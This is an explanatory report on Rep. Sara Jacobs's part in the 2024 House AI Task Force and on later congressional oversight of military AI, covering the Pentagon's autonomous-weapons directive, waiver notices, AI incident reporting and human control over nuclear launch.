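# Sara Jacobs and the 2024 House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

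## What was the task force, and what part did Jacobs have in it?

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in the US House of Representatives who spent most of 2024 working out what Congress should do about AI. On December 17, 2024, they published their final report, which has 273 pages of findings and nonbinding recommendations for Congress on subjects including farming, deepfakes, and the military.

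Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, was one of the task force's 24 members. She also sat on the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. That seat is relevant because a few of the report's recommendations concern nuclear launch and autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action). Her office says she "secured" recommendations in seven areas, including weapons oversight.

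### Creation and mandate

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries of New York created the task force together, and each appointed twelve members. Johnson's office (2024) announced it on February 20, 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Both have some technical background, which is rare in Congress. Obernolte is the only member with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, according to *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force*, an account by the Ripon Society, a Republican-leaning policy group, of an event it hosted after the report came out. Lieu calls himself "a recovering Computer Science major".

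The even split is unusual because the majority party normally takes more seats on a House committee. Armed Services, for example, had 31 Republicans and 28 Democrats in September 2024. Neither party had enough members on the task force to approve a recommendation alone.

The leaders asked for a report containing guiding principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals, and wanted the members to consult the committees with authority over each subject. Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* cited a tracker that listed 78 AI-related bills since 2023. The announcement gave the task force no legislative power, so it could not pass any of these bills or send them to the House floor. In the House, the standing committees do most of that work.

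### Why Jacobs was a plausible choice

Neither leader explained any individual appointment. The announcement says that the members had relevant experience and represented "key committees of jurisdiction", so the reasons for picking Jacobs have to be inferred, though they are not hard to guess.

Jacobs had been the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Africa since February 2023, when her office announced the post in *Rep. Sara Jacobs Elected Ranking Member of House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee* (2023). ("Ranking member" is the House's term for the senior member from the minority party.) She also sat on the House Armed Services Committee. *The Findings and Recommendations of the Commission on the National Defense Strategy* (2026), the printed record of a hearing, includes that committee's roster for September 2024. Jacobs is the only Democrat on both that roster and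 the task force's membership list, and Richard McCormick of Georgia is the only Republican. She still held the Armed Services seat and the Africa post in January 2026, when House Democratic Leader Hakeem Jeffries's office (2026) announced her nomination to a party leadership position.

Jacobs's seat on the Armed Services Committee matters largely because the committee writes the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defense policy. The Senate writes its own version, and the two chambers then settle on a common text. Each NDAA is named for the fiscal year it covers, so Congress passed the FY2025 NDAA in December 2024. Most bills in Congress fail, but Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, called the NDAA "the only piece of legislation that passes every single year" and said it had done so for 63 years, according to the House Armed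 Services Committee's *Organizational Meeting for the 118th Congress* (2023). A member who wants a rule about military AI to become law has no better bill to put it in. Of the task force's 24 members, only Jacobs and one other could work on the NDAA from inside the committee.

Her Armed Services seat should not be given too much weight, though, because she was not on the subcommittee that dealt most directly with the Pentagon's AI work. That was the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, and the roster in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025) shows that Jacobs was not a member. The subcommittee questioned the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer in March 2024, and McCormick, who was a member, sent in written questions after the hearing. Jacobs's own subcommittees covered intelligence and special operations,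 and seapower, according to her office's undated page *Committees And Caucuses*. The page also lists her as a vice chair of the AI Working Group of the New Democrat Coalition, a bloc of centrist House Democrats. If she already had that role in February 2024, it would have been a third reason to appoint her.

When Jacobs joined the task force, she said that US laws were outdated and that Congress had "largely failed to keep up with technology". Her statement, published by her office on February 20, 2024 as *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also sets out her aims. She wanted to widen access to the opportunities that AI creates and to protect people against bias and discrimination. She also wanted the governance of AI worldwide to draw on voices from the Global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, and she warned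 that AI could otherwise become a tool for democratic backsliding. The statement cites her Africa post but not her Armed Services seat, and it doesn't mention weapons or the military. A one-paragraph press statement can't cover everything, but it is the best evidence of what she hoped to get from the task force at the start.

### How the members worked

The task force consulted more than 100 experts and, according to the Ripon Society's account of Obernolte's talk, met 25 times in 2024. Its members came from 20 committees, according to DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), a law firm's summary of the report and its launch press conference.

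An appendix to the report lists the task force's panels by subject. Most entries name outside experts, but the national security entry lists only the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. If the list is complete, the members' formal briefings on military AI came entirely from government bodies that use it or oversee its use, with no independent specialist in arms control or the laws of war. Members may well have heard from such specialists privately, and some certainly gathered material on their own. For example, Ami Bera, a California Democrat and a doctor, sent healthcare organizations a request for information, according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare.

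### The report and its legal weight

The report has 15 chapters, each on one area of policy, such as data privacy, national security, healthcare or energy. The chapters contain 66 key findings in total. The main text has 89 recommendations, but the co-chairs' letter at the front gives the number as 85. Later accounts repeat the discrepancy, with DLA Piper counting 89 and Kudrin and colleagues 85. Obernolte later said there were "over 80".

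Seven principles frame the chapters. As ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report*, a summary from the American engineering society, lists them, they ask Congress to:

- identify what is new about an AI issue;
- promote innovation;
- protect against risks and harms;
- equip the government with AI;
- rely on sectoral regulators, meaning federal agencies that each enforce the law in one field, such as housing, lending or employment;
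- proceed in increments;
- keep humans at the center of policy.

Principles this broad are easy for 24 people from two parties to sign, but they leave many decisions to others.

According to DLA Piper, the report does not endorse any specific bill. For a recommendation to become law, a member of Congress has to turn it into a bill, both chambers have to pass it, and the president has to sign it or Congress has to override a veto. Obernolte said the members wrote the report to serve as "a checklist for future congresses". Lieu called it "only the first step" in a statement that Rep. Hakeem Jeffries's office published in *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*.

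Kudrin and colleagues thought the report went further than the Senate's equivalent, a May 2024 policy roadmap that critics had faulted for lacking specific proposals. But they found it unclear whether the House report would shape legislation, since the incoming Trump administration wanted light regulation of AI. The task force's work ended when it delivered the report. Obernolte and Bera both hoped that the leaders would replace the task force with a select committee, which the House sets up for a particular subject. Obernolte wanted one because he thought nearly every policy committee would have to act on some part of the report, and somebody had to get them started.

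### How far Jacobs's influence can be traced

On the day the report came out, the task force's members held a press conference, and Rep. Sara Jacobs's office issued a press release, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Secures Key Wins in Bipartisan AI Task Force Report* (2024). The release credits her with having "secured many principles and recommendations" on seven issues. One of them is "kinetic weapons systems", meaning weapons that do physical damage, as opposed to, for example, cyberattacks.

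Saying that Jacobs secured something implies both that the report contains it and that it is there because of her. The first claim is easy enough to check. The office does not say which recommendations it means, so the middle column below gives the nearest match, based mostly on the summaries by DLA Piper and by Kudrin and colleagues. The last column shows whether Jacobs had raised the subject when she joined.

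| Area the office lists | Nearest match in the report | In Jacobs's February 2024 statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of sectoral agencies | Give sectoral regulators the resources and expertise to handle AI risks | No |
| Privacy and data protection | Keep privacy laws general and technology-neutral | No |
| Bias | Have agencies guard against discriminatory decisions | Yes |
| Global AI governance | Continue US engagement in international standards | Yes |
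| Transparency | Be open with the people whom AI systems affect | No |
| Oversight of kinetic weapons systems | Continue oversight of autonomous weapons policies | No |
| Equitable access | Broaden participation in AI education | Yes |

The report has something in each of the seven areas, although the match for equitable access is loose. Jacobs had raised three of them ten months earlier. That overlap is consistent with her having pushed for them, but also with her having been one of several members who wanted the same things.

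The second claim is much harder to test. When a committee amends a bill, it usually leaves numbered amendments with a sponsor's name on each, and often a recorded vote, whereas the task force published a finished text. The report's six appendices cover the task force's members, its events, existing government policies, areas for future work, the technology and the problem of defining AI, and none records who proposed what. In their joint press release on receiving the report, Johnson and Jeffries thanked the two chairs by name and the other members as a group. DLA Piper calls the report a "consensus-driven final work product" and does not mention Jacobs. Kudrin and colleagues do not mention her either, though they do mention Bera and another Democratic member, Don Beyer of Virginia.

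Jacobs's own public remarks do not show what she contributed to the report. Her only known remarks about the task force from 2024 are in two press releases, issued in February and December. At the December press conference, she claimed less than her office did. She said she was "proud" of the report, "pleased" with what it had on international collaboration and "glad" that it recommended stronger sectoral regulators, but she did not say she was responsible for any of this. The only thing she said she had "championed" was language in that year's NDAA, a separate document. The word "secured" comes from the headline and opening paragraph of the December release, and her office is the only source for the claim that she secured any of the seven items.

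Congressional offices routinely write such releases, and other members also connected the report to their own work. In a statement that Augusta Free Press carried in *House task force on AI releases first report of recommendations*, Beyer pointed out that the report backs a permanent National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers, and that a bill Beyer co-leads would create one. Beyer's claim is narrower than the one Jacobs's office made, and anyone can check it because a bill lists its sponsors.

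In at least one of the seven areas, sectoral regulation, the report would very likely have taken the same approach without Jacobs. She said that the recommendation "mirrors" legislation she had been working on for two years. But Obernolte, the Republican chair, favored the idea strongly enough to open the press conference with it, and members of both parties repeated it, according to DLA Piper.

If Jacobs influenced any part of the report, weapons oversight is the most reasonable guess. She was one of only two members, out of 24, who sat on the Armed Services Committee, and the only Democrat. The task force's formal panel on national security heard from nobody outside the government, so a member who knew something about the subject may have had more influence than usual. But the other Armed Services member, McCormick, sat on the subcommittee that dealt with the Pentagon's AI, so he was at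 least as well placed to shape the national security chapter.

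## What did the report recommend on autonomous weapons, and what has Jacobs done about them since?

The task force recommended that Congress keep watching the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, but did not propose a ban or any new limit on what the military may build. Jacobs's office has since credited her with a law that requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it skips its own review of an autonomous weapon. She has also asked for a study of AI models in security decisions and proposed a program for reporting AI failures, which has passed only the House.

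### The national security chapter

The chapter runs from page 39 to page 53 of the report and has five findings and four recommendations. The findings mostly support faster adoption of AI by the Pentagon, with little alarm about autonomous weapons. According to them, AI is critical to national security, and US adversaries are already using it for military purposes.

The report recommended that Congress oversee the military's AI work, support AI training for Pentagon staff, keep overseeing autonomous weapons policy, and support international cooperation on military AI. For general oversight, the members suggested briefings, hearings and letters, and wanted Congress to hear from people "inside and outside the government", according to The Washington Times (2024). That advice is sensible, though the task force's national security panel listed only government bodies. The newspaper also reported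 that the members wanted the House Armed Services Committee to take the lead, so much of the follow-up fell to Jacobs's committee.

The report recommends that Congress "continue robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. The Washington Times read the chapter as a call for Congress to play "a more aggressive role". That may be a fair reading of the advice on hearings, but it overstates the recommendation on autonomous weapons, since "continue" implies that Congress was already doing roughly the right thing.

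Jacobs's office described the same recommendation as "robust oversight of kinetic weapons systems". "Robust oversight" matches the recommendation's wording, but "kinetic weapons systems" would also include rifles and ordinary artillery. Someone who read only the press release could think the task force wanted closer scrutiny of weapons in general, when it had asked Congress to keep overseeing one Pentagon policy.

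### How Directive 3000.09 works

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon updated it in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the update lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a list of ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Michael Horowitz, the official who ran the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change".

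Contrary to what many people believe, the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop" (a person who approves each attack), and that phrase never appears in Pentagon policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. An article in Lawfare likewise says that the directive only determines when a weapon needs extra scrutiny before the military can develop it.

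In outline, the process works like this:

1. Officials decide whether the weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile, engages only targets that an operator has selected.
2. They check for exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons generally skip the senior review, and so do some defensive systems that work under an operator's supervision, such as guns that shoot down missiles heading for a ship. Cyber weapons are exempt too.
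3. If no exemption applies, three senior officials must approve the weapon before development begins.
4. Senior officials review it again before the military fields it.
5. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review.

The exemptions and the waiver both date from 2012. Gubrud (2015), a critic of the policy, pointed out that the 2012 version allowed waivers for "urgent military operational need". He was more worried about semi-autonomous weapons, which it exempted from the certification requirement.

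The directive's main standard requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). People who use the weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the laws of war.

The directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate, and the phrase has never had a clear definition, as Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* for the Arms Control Association. For example, the directive doesn't rule out a commander sending a drone into an area with orders to destroy any tank it finds there. The commander would have used judgment about the place, the time and the type of target, but nobody would have chosen the particular tank.

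There is a decent argument for leaving the standard loose, since no single rule about human approval would suit both a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a drone that might search for vehicles for hours. But it's hard to show that anyone has broken a standard this flexible. The task force left the standard unchanged and used the stricter-sounding phrase "meaningful human control" only for nuclear launch.

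### The waiver notice

The Pentagon can waive Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress because a directive is an internal order. But Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, which Congress passed in December 2025, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees of any waiver within 30 days of issuing it. Each notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration, and a description of the weapon or technology. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex.

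The FY2025 NDAA required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Section 1061 also amends that requirement so that the reports must cover legal reviews.

President Trump signed the FY2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025, after the House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, according to Goss in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*. The waiver notice requirement is permanent because it now has its own place in the U.S. Code, as *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*.

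Jacobs's credit for the notice provision rests on her office's word. Its statement, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against FY26 NDAA* (2025), lists the notice among the provisions she "secured" and explains why she opposed the bill as a whole. The law does not name an author. Her seat on the committee makes the claim plausible, and the office describes the provision accurately this time, including the 30 days and the three things a notice must contain.

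The provision's link to the task force is also loose. The report recommended oversight of the directive, and a waiver notice fits that recommendation, but the report did not call for this particular rule. Jacobs's office does not mention the report when it lists the provision.

### What Congress would learn from a waiver

Suppose the Pentagon has a new attack drone that finds and strikes vehicles by itself. The directive covers it, no exemption applies, and commanders fighting a war want it immediately. On March 1, the deputy secretary waives the senior review.

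The Pentagon then has until March 31 to notify Congress. By then the drone could have been in combat for four weeks. In the notice, the Pentagon might explain that troops urgently needed a weapon that works when the enemy jams its radio link, describe the drone in general terms, and say it expects the waiver to last one year. It could put anything sensitive in the classified annex.

The notice would go to the House and Senate armed services and appropriations committees. As a member of House Armed Services, Jacobs could expect to see it. Most other members of Congress would not receive it, and neither would the public, because the law does not require it to be published.

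Section 1061 does not require the Pentagon to include test results in the notice, so the committees might not learn how often the drone mistakes a bus for a military truck. The notice also wouldn't have to cover where commanders are using the drone, how much they supervise it, or whether it has killed the wrong people. Committee members could ask about all of this, and the notice would at least give them a reason to.

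If the Pentagon instead fielded the same drone as a semi-autonomous weapon, with an operator selecting each target, officials might treat it as exempt from senior review even though it could still choose targets by itself. Without a review requirement, there would be nothing to waive, so Congress would get no notice. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the military already fields some weapons as semi-autonomous that could run fully autonomously. Congress would also get no waiver notice about a drone that passed the review, even if the reviewers had been careless.

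### Is notice enough?

The rule is useful because Congress can't question a decision it doesn't know about. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, counts it among the most important AI oversight provisions in the FY2026 NDAA. Requiring notice doesn't delay an urgent deployment, which probably made the rule easier to accept for a Congress that wants faster adoption. It also gives officials some incentive to have a good reason for a waiver, since they know the committees will read it.

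One objection is that notifying Congress doesn't restrain the Pentagon. Congress has no vote on a waiver, and Section 1061 does not limit how many waivers the Pentagon can issue or how long they can last. The Pentagon could cite "urgent need" every time. Committees that disliked a waiver could hold a hearing, but to stop it they would have to persuade both chambers to change the law or cut off the money, possibly over a president's veto.

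The objection is right that, under this rule alone, a Pentagon that doesn't mind criticism could waive every review and still comply. But Congress would need to know about the waivers before it could do anything stronger, and until 2025 the Pentagon had no duty to report each one within a fixed time. The rule is a modest improvement, and about as much as the task force's recommendation could support. Members who want actual limits on autonomous weapons will need to base them on something other than the report.

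### The survey request

AI poses risks beyond autonomous weapons because it can also influence human decisions. If officers ask a language model for advice and it tends to recommend escalation, they may follow its advice without noticing the tendency.

Jacobs raised this in July 2025, while the House Armed Services Committee was preparing its version of the FY2026 NDAA. The cover sheet of the committee's *Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation En Bloc Package #1* (2025), a bundle of amendments, describes her request for the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer to survey existing work on the "preferences, tendencies, and potential influence" of AI models in national security decisions.

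The text in the package has a title about the preferences and tendencies of AI models, but instead orders a report by March 1, 2026 on how the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior officers, uses AI decision aids in "routine, non-lethal workflows". The report was to cover successful uses, lessons learned, ethical and security concerns, and ways to spread good practice, but was not required to examine the models' preferences.

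This looks like a clerical mistake. The same package has another request from Jacobs, which the cover sheet describes as covering AI tools in "non-combat daily operations and workflows", and the printed text fits that description much better. The mistake would be minor, but it matters to anyone who wants to credit Jacobs with getting the survey, because the cover sheet shows that she asked for one but the printed text would not have produced it.

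Even with the right wording, the request would have been weaker than the waiver notice because it was for the report that accompanies the bill, where a committee tells the Pentagon what it wants to know. Such requests are not law, though the Pentagon usually answers them.

### The incident reporting program

In 2026, Jacobs made a more ambitious proposal with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would have the Pentagon set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The program would find, analyze and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's AI systems, from development and testing through use in the field, including problems that arise when people and machines work together. Jacobs said the aim was to catch failures "before they turn into catastrophes", according to her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Introduces Bipartisan Legislation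 to Address AI Weaknesses and Failures* (2026).

The program would cover much of what the waiver notice doesn't. It would apply to AI systems across the department, so it should catch a semi-autonomous drone that keeps misidentifying vehicles, or planning software that gives bad advice. It would also cover what happens once a system is in military use and the senior review is over. But the office's description doesn't mention any duty to tell Congress about incidents, and a program that only the Pentagon can see might make weapons safer without making oversight any easier.

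None of the four recommendations in the national security chapter is for such a program, so Jacobs has gone further here than the task force. Her part is also easier to establish, since she introduced the legislation with two other members. They announced it on August 31, 2026, nearly six weeks after the House passed the same idea as part of the FY2027 NDAA.

### Where the FY2027 NDAA and the directive stand

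As of early December 2026, the FY2027 NDAA was not law. The House passed its version on July 22 by 216 to 212, mostly along party lines, with Democrats objecting to the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. Lee (2026) reported in Time's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that House Republicans also arranged to attach the SAVE America Act, a disputed bill on voter identification, before sending the package to the Senate. In November, the Senate's spending committee still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number in its summary *Defense, 2027*.

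Jacobs's incident program therefore depends on a bill that is facing unusual difficulty this year, though the program's chances of staying in the bill look reasonable. According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft includes a similar proposal, a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Negotiators can usually keep a provision more easily when both chambers want roughly the same thing.

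The two versions differ more on autonomous weapons themselves. The Senate committee's draft would write the directive's review process into law. It would also require that operators can supervise and stop a weapon, and that the weapon records how it selected targets. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* criticizes the draft for still not spelling out what human judgment would look like. That seems right, because the draft covers the controls a person must have but not how much thought the person must give to each attack.

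The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. It instructs the department to update its own directive. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, it would also require the Pentagon to set or revise guidelines for AI that helps plan operations or recommends targets.

The Senate draft would give much of the testing to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's independent weapons tester. Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Jacobs's office said in 2025 that she had helped block earlier efforts to weaken the testing office.

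On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum calls for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which the Office of Sen. Ruben Gallego quoted when it announced a letter of protest. Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that a quick rewrite would shorten testing and weaken human judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that he wanted answers by June 26.

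The 90 days ran out in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public version. The Pentagon has also been planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. On December 2, Vincent (2026) reported on the plans in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command.

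The rewrite could make the waiver notices less useful to Congress. Section 1061 applies to "any successor directive", so the Pentagon can't avoid it by issuing a new one. But the Pentagon could narrow the senior review or exempt more weapons from it. It would then need fewer waivers, and Congress would receive fewer notices even as the military fielded more autonomous weapons. The Senate draft would guard against this by writing the review into law, so the Pentagon could not remove it on its own. The House bill that contains Jacobs's incident program would leave decisions about the review largely to the Pentagon.

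## What did the report recommend on nuclear launch, and how did Jacobs's own work bear on it?

The task force asked Congress to support the Pentagon's policy of "meaningful human control over the launch of nuclear weapons". The policy was already two years old, and the House had approved a similar statement in the FY2025 NDAA six days before the report came out. Jacobs voted against that bill, though she probably helped get the statement into it. No known amendment of hers contains the statement.

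### Where the policy comes from

The Biden administration set out the policy in its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which explains what US nuclear weapons are for and how the government manages them. The administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States, Britain and France had made much the same promise in a joint paper in August 2022.

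A human "in the loop" has to act before the system can proceed, whereas one "on the loop" can only stop a system that otherwise proceeds by itself. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop for ordinary weapons, so the nuclear policy is stricter.

The report's phrase "meaningful human control" differs from the review's wording and may have come from a 2023 bill in which Lieu, the task force's co-chair, had used it. The phrase has no agreed definition, and in December 2024 Russia objected to its use in international agreements for that reason.

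The report's clause is also narrower than the review. Read literally, it covers only the launch, while the review also calls for human involvement in the critical steps that inform the president. Suppose an AI system that monitors satellite data wrongly reports missiles heading for the United States, and the president, with minutes to decide, orders a launch. This would satisfy the clause because people controlled the launch, even though they acted on a machine's mistake.

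The policy was easy for either party to support. Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons in November 2024, a month before the report. In May 2026, the Trump administration repeated the promise to keep a human "in the loop."

### What Jacobs said about it

At the December 17 press conference, Jacobs said that AI and autonomous systems would have major implications for the battlefield. She said some uses could save service members' time and lives while others could be "incredibly dangerous", so she was proud that the report backed human control over nuclear launch. She added that this "complements language that I championed in this year's NDAA", according to her office.

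Jacobs didn't say which language she meant. It could be Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, which deals with AI and nuclear weapons, or a requirement for reports on lethal autonomous weapons, which she had proposed in committee that May. Section 1638 fits better because she had just been talking about nuclear launch.

### What Section 1638 does

Section 1638 has two parts, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces in full. (AGORA is a database of AI laws and policies.)

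The first part is a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of Congress's opinion. It describes how AI could make strategic communications and early warning networks more secure, reduce the risk of collateral damage by making planning more efficient, and model how weapons function, which helps the government maintain its stockpile. It also warns that "particular care" is necessary so that AI doesn't make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

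The second part is a statement of policy. It is US policy, under this part, that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and the text names three ways that could happen:

- through the functionality of weapons systems;
- through the validation of communications from command authorities, which is how a crew knows that an order is genuine;
- through the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons.

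A positive human action is something a person does, such as turning a key. Requiring one means a launch can't go ahead merely because nobody objected in time.

This covers some dangers that the task force's clause does not mention, such as an AI system that accepts a forged order as real. But the principle of human action applies only to carrying out the president's decision, not to the advice that leads to it. The section also doesn't define "positive human actions" or require anyone to report on whether the Pentagon complies.

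Supporters have described the statement of policy in stronger terms than it uses. Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, credits it with "ensuring human control" in a press release, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes it as directing that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control". But the statement uses "should not" rather than "must", and the phrase "meaningful human control" isn't in the section. The center wanted Congress to extend the policy to every strategic decision about escalating violence, arguing that AI should never decide whether to start a war.

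### Why a ban would be stronger

In the version of the FY2025 NDAA that the House passed in June 2024, Section 1627 is a one-sentence statement that it is US policy to keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear decisions. Section 1624 bars the Pentagon from spending that year's money on cutting deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level, with a few exceptions, such as maintenance (Bill Sponsor, *Servicemember Quality of Life Improvement and National Defense Authorization Act*, 2024).

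An official who paid for software that weakened human control over launch would go against the policy in Section 1627, but nothing in that section would block the payment. If Congress barred such spending, the payment would be illegal, and auditors could find it.

Members of Congress tend to fight harder over binding provisions. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, tries every year to change nuclear policy through amendments to the NDAA. One amendment, in June 2026, would have repealed the legal requirement to keep 400 missiles deployed. Jacobs spoke in favor of it, arguing that it would make the Pentagon provide analysis without eliminating any missiles, but the committee rejected it (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

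In 2023, Lieu and Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a bill to ban AI launches. It would have prohibited federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control", according to AGORA's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The bill defined such control as human control over which targets the system selected and engaged, as well as the time, place and manner of its use.

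The House bill was referred to two committees on April 26, 2023, the day Lieu introduced it, and CongressDocket (2023) lists no action after that. It had 26 sponsors, including some Republicans, according to BillTrack50. That July, Lieu tried again with an amendment to the FY2024 NDAA that would have required the Pentagon to set up a system guaranteeing human control over any nuclear launch (Kasperowicz, 2023, *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand 'human control' in defense policy bill*, Fox News). The amendment evidently didn't become law, since Encode said after Section 1638 passed that there had previously been "zero laws" on AI in nuclear weapons systems.

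In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, also proposed banning the use of AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Slotkin, *AI Guardrails Act*, 2026).

The best argument for Section 1638 is that it passed. As a law, it is also harder to undo than the Nuclear Posture Review, which a new president can replace without Congress. Since the Pentagon already promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launch, a ban might change little today. If a future administration abandoned that promise, Congress could cite Section 1638, but the Lieu and Markey bill would have gone further by cutting off funding.

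### Looking for Jacobs in the bill's history

Jacobs was one of 14 members who joined Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, in introducing the House version of the FY2025 NDAA on April 18, 2024, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8070* (2024).

The committee amended the bill on May 22. One package of amendments, published by the House Armed Services Committee (2024), includes a proposal from Jacobs for annual reports on how the Pentagon approves lethal autonomous weapons and waives its reviews of them. The proposal doesn't concern nuclear launch, but it is the best-documented part of her work on military AI that year because the amendment has her name on it. A requirement for reports on lethal autonomous weapons reached the final law. The proposal also shows that she was interested in waivers more than a year before the FY2026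 NDAA required the Pentagon to notify Congress of each one.

The Space Foundation's *House Armed Services Committee* (2024) records that the committee also adopted a package of amendments from its strategic forces subcommittee. That subcommittee handles nuclear weapons, which Jacobs's own subcommittees did not cover.

When the bill reached the full House, the House Rules Committee's *Providing for Consideration of the Bill (H.R. 8070)* (2024) listed the 350 amendments that members could offer on the floor. Jacobs's name is on four of them, which deal with cluster munitions, illness from unsafe housing, reports on security cooperation, and training to prevent sexual abuse. None of the 350 is about AI in nuclear launch. Section 1627 was in the bill the House passed on June 14, so it must have come from the committee's text. The section nearly repeats the Nuclear Posture Review and doesn't mention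 AI.

The AI wording came later. House and Senate negotiators released a common text on December 7, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2024), and the final law included Section 1638. The section's AI language must have come from the Senate or the negotiations, where members can press for a provision without filing an amendment.

The evidence for Jacobs's part is therefore her own remark and Encode's press release, which names Markey, Lieu and Jacobs as "congressional champions" of the measure. Encode isn't neutral, since it says it helped develop key aspects of Section 1638, and advocacy groups like to thank their allies. But it worked with the offices of both armed services committees, so it had some reason to know who had helped. Of the two House members it named, only Jacobs sat on the House Armed Services Committee. It's believable that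 she championed the provision, but there's no good evidence that she wrote it.

### Why she voted against the bills

The committee had approved its version of the FY2025 NDAA by 57 to 1 in May 2024. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, cast the only vote against it, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Taxpayer Takeaways from the House NDAA Markup*, so Jacobs didn't oppose the bill at that stage.

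On December 11, she voted against the final version because it banned gender-affirming care for service members' dependents and left out her provision to have TRICARE, the military's health insurance, cover IVF for service members and their spouses, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2024). She had proposed IVF coverage in committee in May, in another package from the House Armed Services Committee (2024). In her statement on the vote, she praised other parts of the bill but didn't mention AI or nuclear weapons.

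Jacobs voted against the FY2026 bill in committee on July 15, 2025, because it did not limit the use of troops in domestic law enforcement. She was particularly angry about the military's conduct in Los Angeles. Her office's *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (2025) nevertheless lists several AI provisions she had "secured" in the same bill. Besides the waiver notice, they included a briefing on how the Pentagon ensures that humans authorize each use of force, and a report on the Pentagon's contract with Elon Musk's company xAI. She opposed the bill again on the House floor.

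The committee approved the FY2027 bill by 44 to 12 on June 4, 2026, according to MeriTalk, and Jacobs again voted no. She objected to its $1.15 trillion total and to the lack of limits on how President Trump uses the military, citing deployments to American cities and strikes in Iran and off the coast of Venezuela. *Rep. Sara Jacobs Votes Against NDAA Due to Lack of Constraints* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) gives these reasons and lists what she won in the bill.

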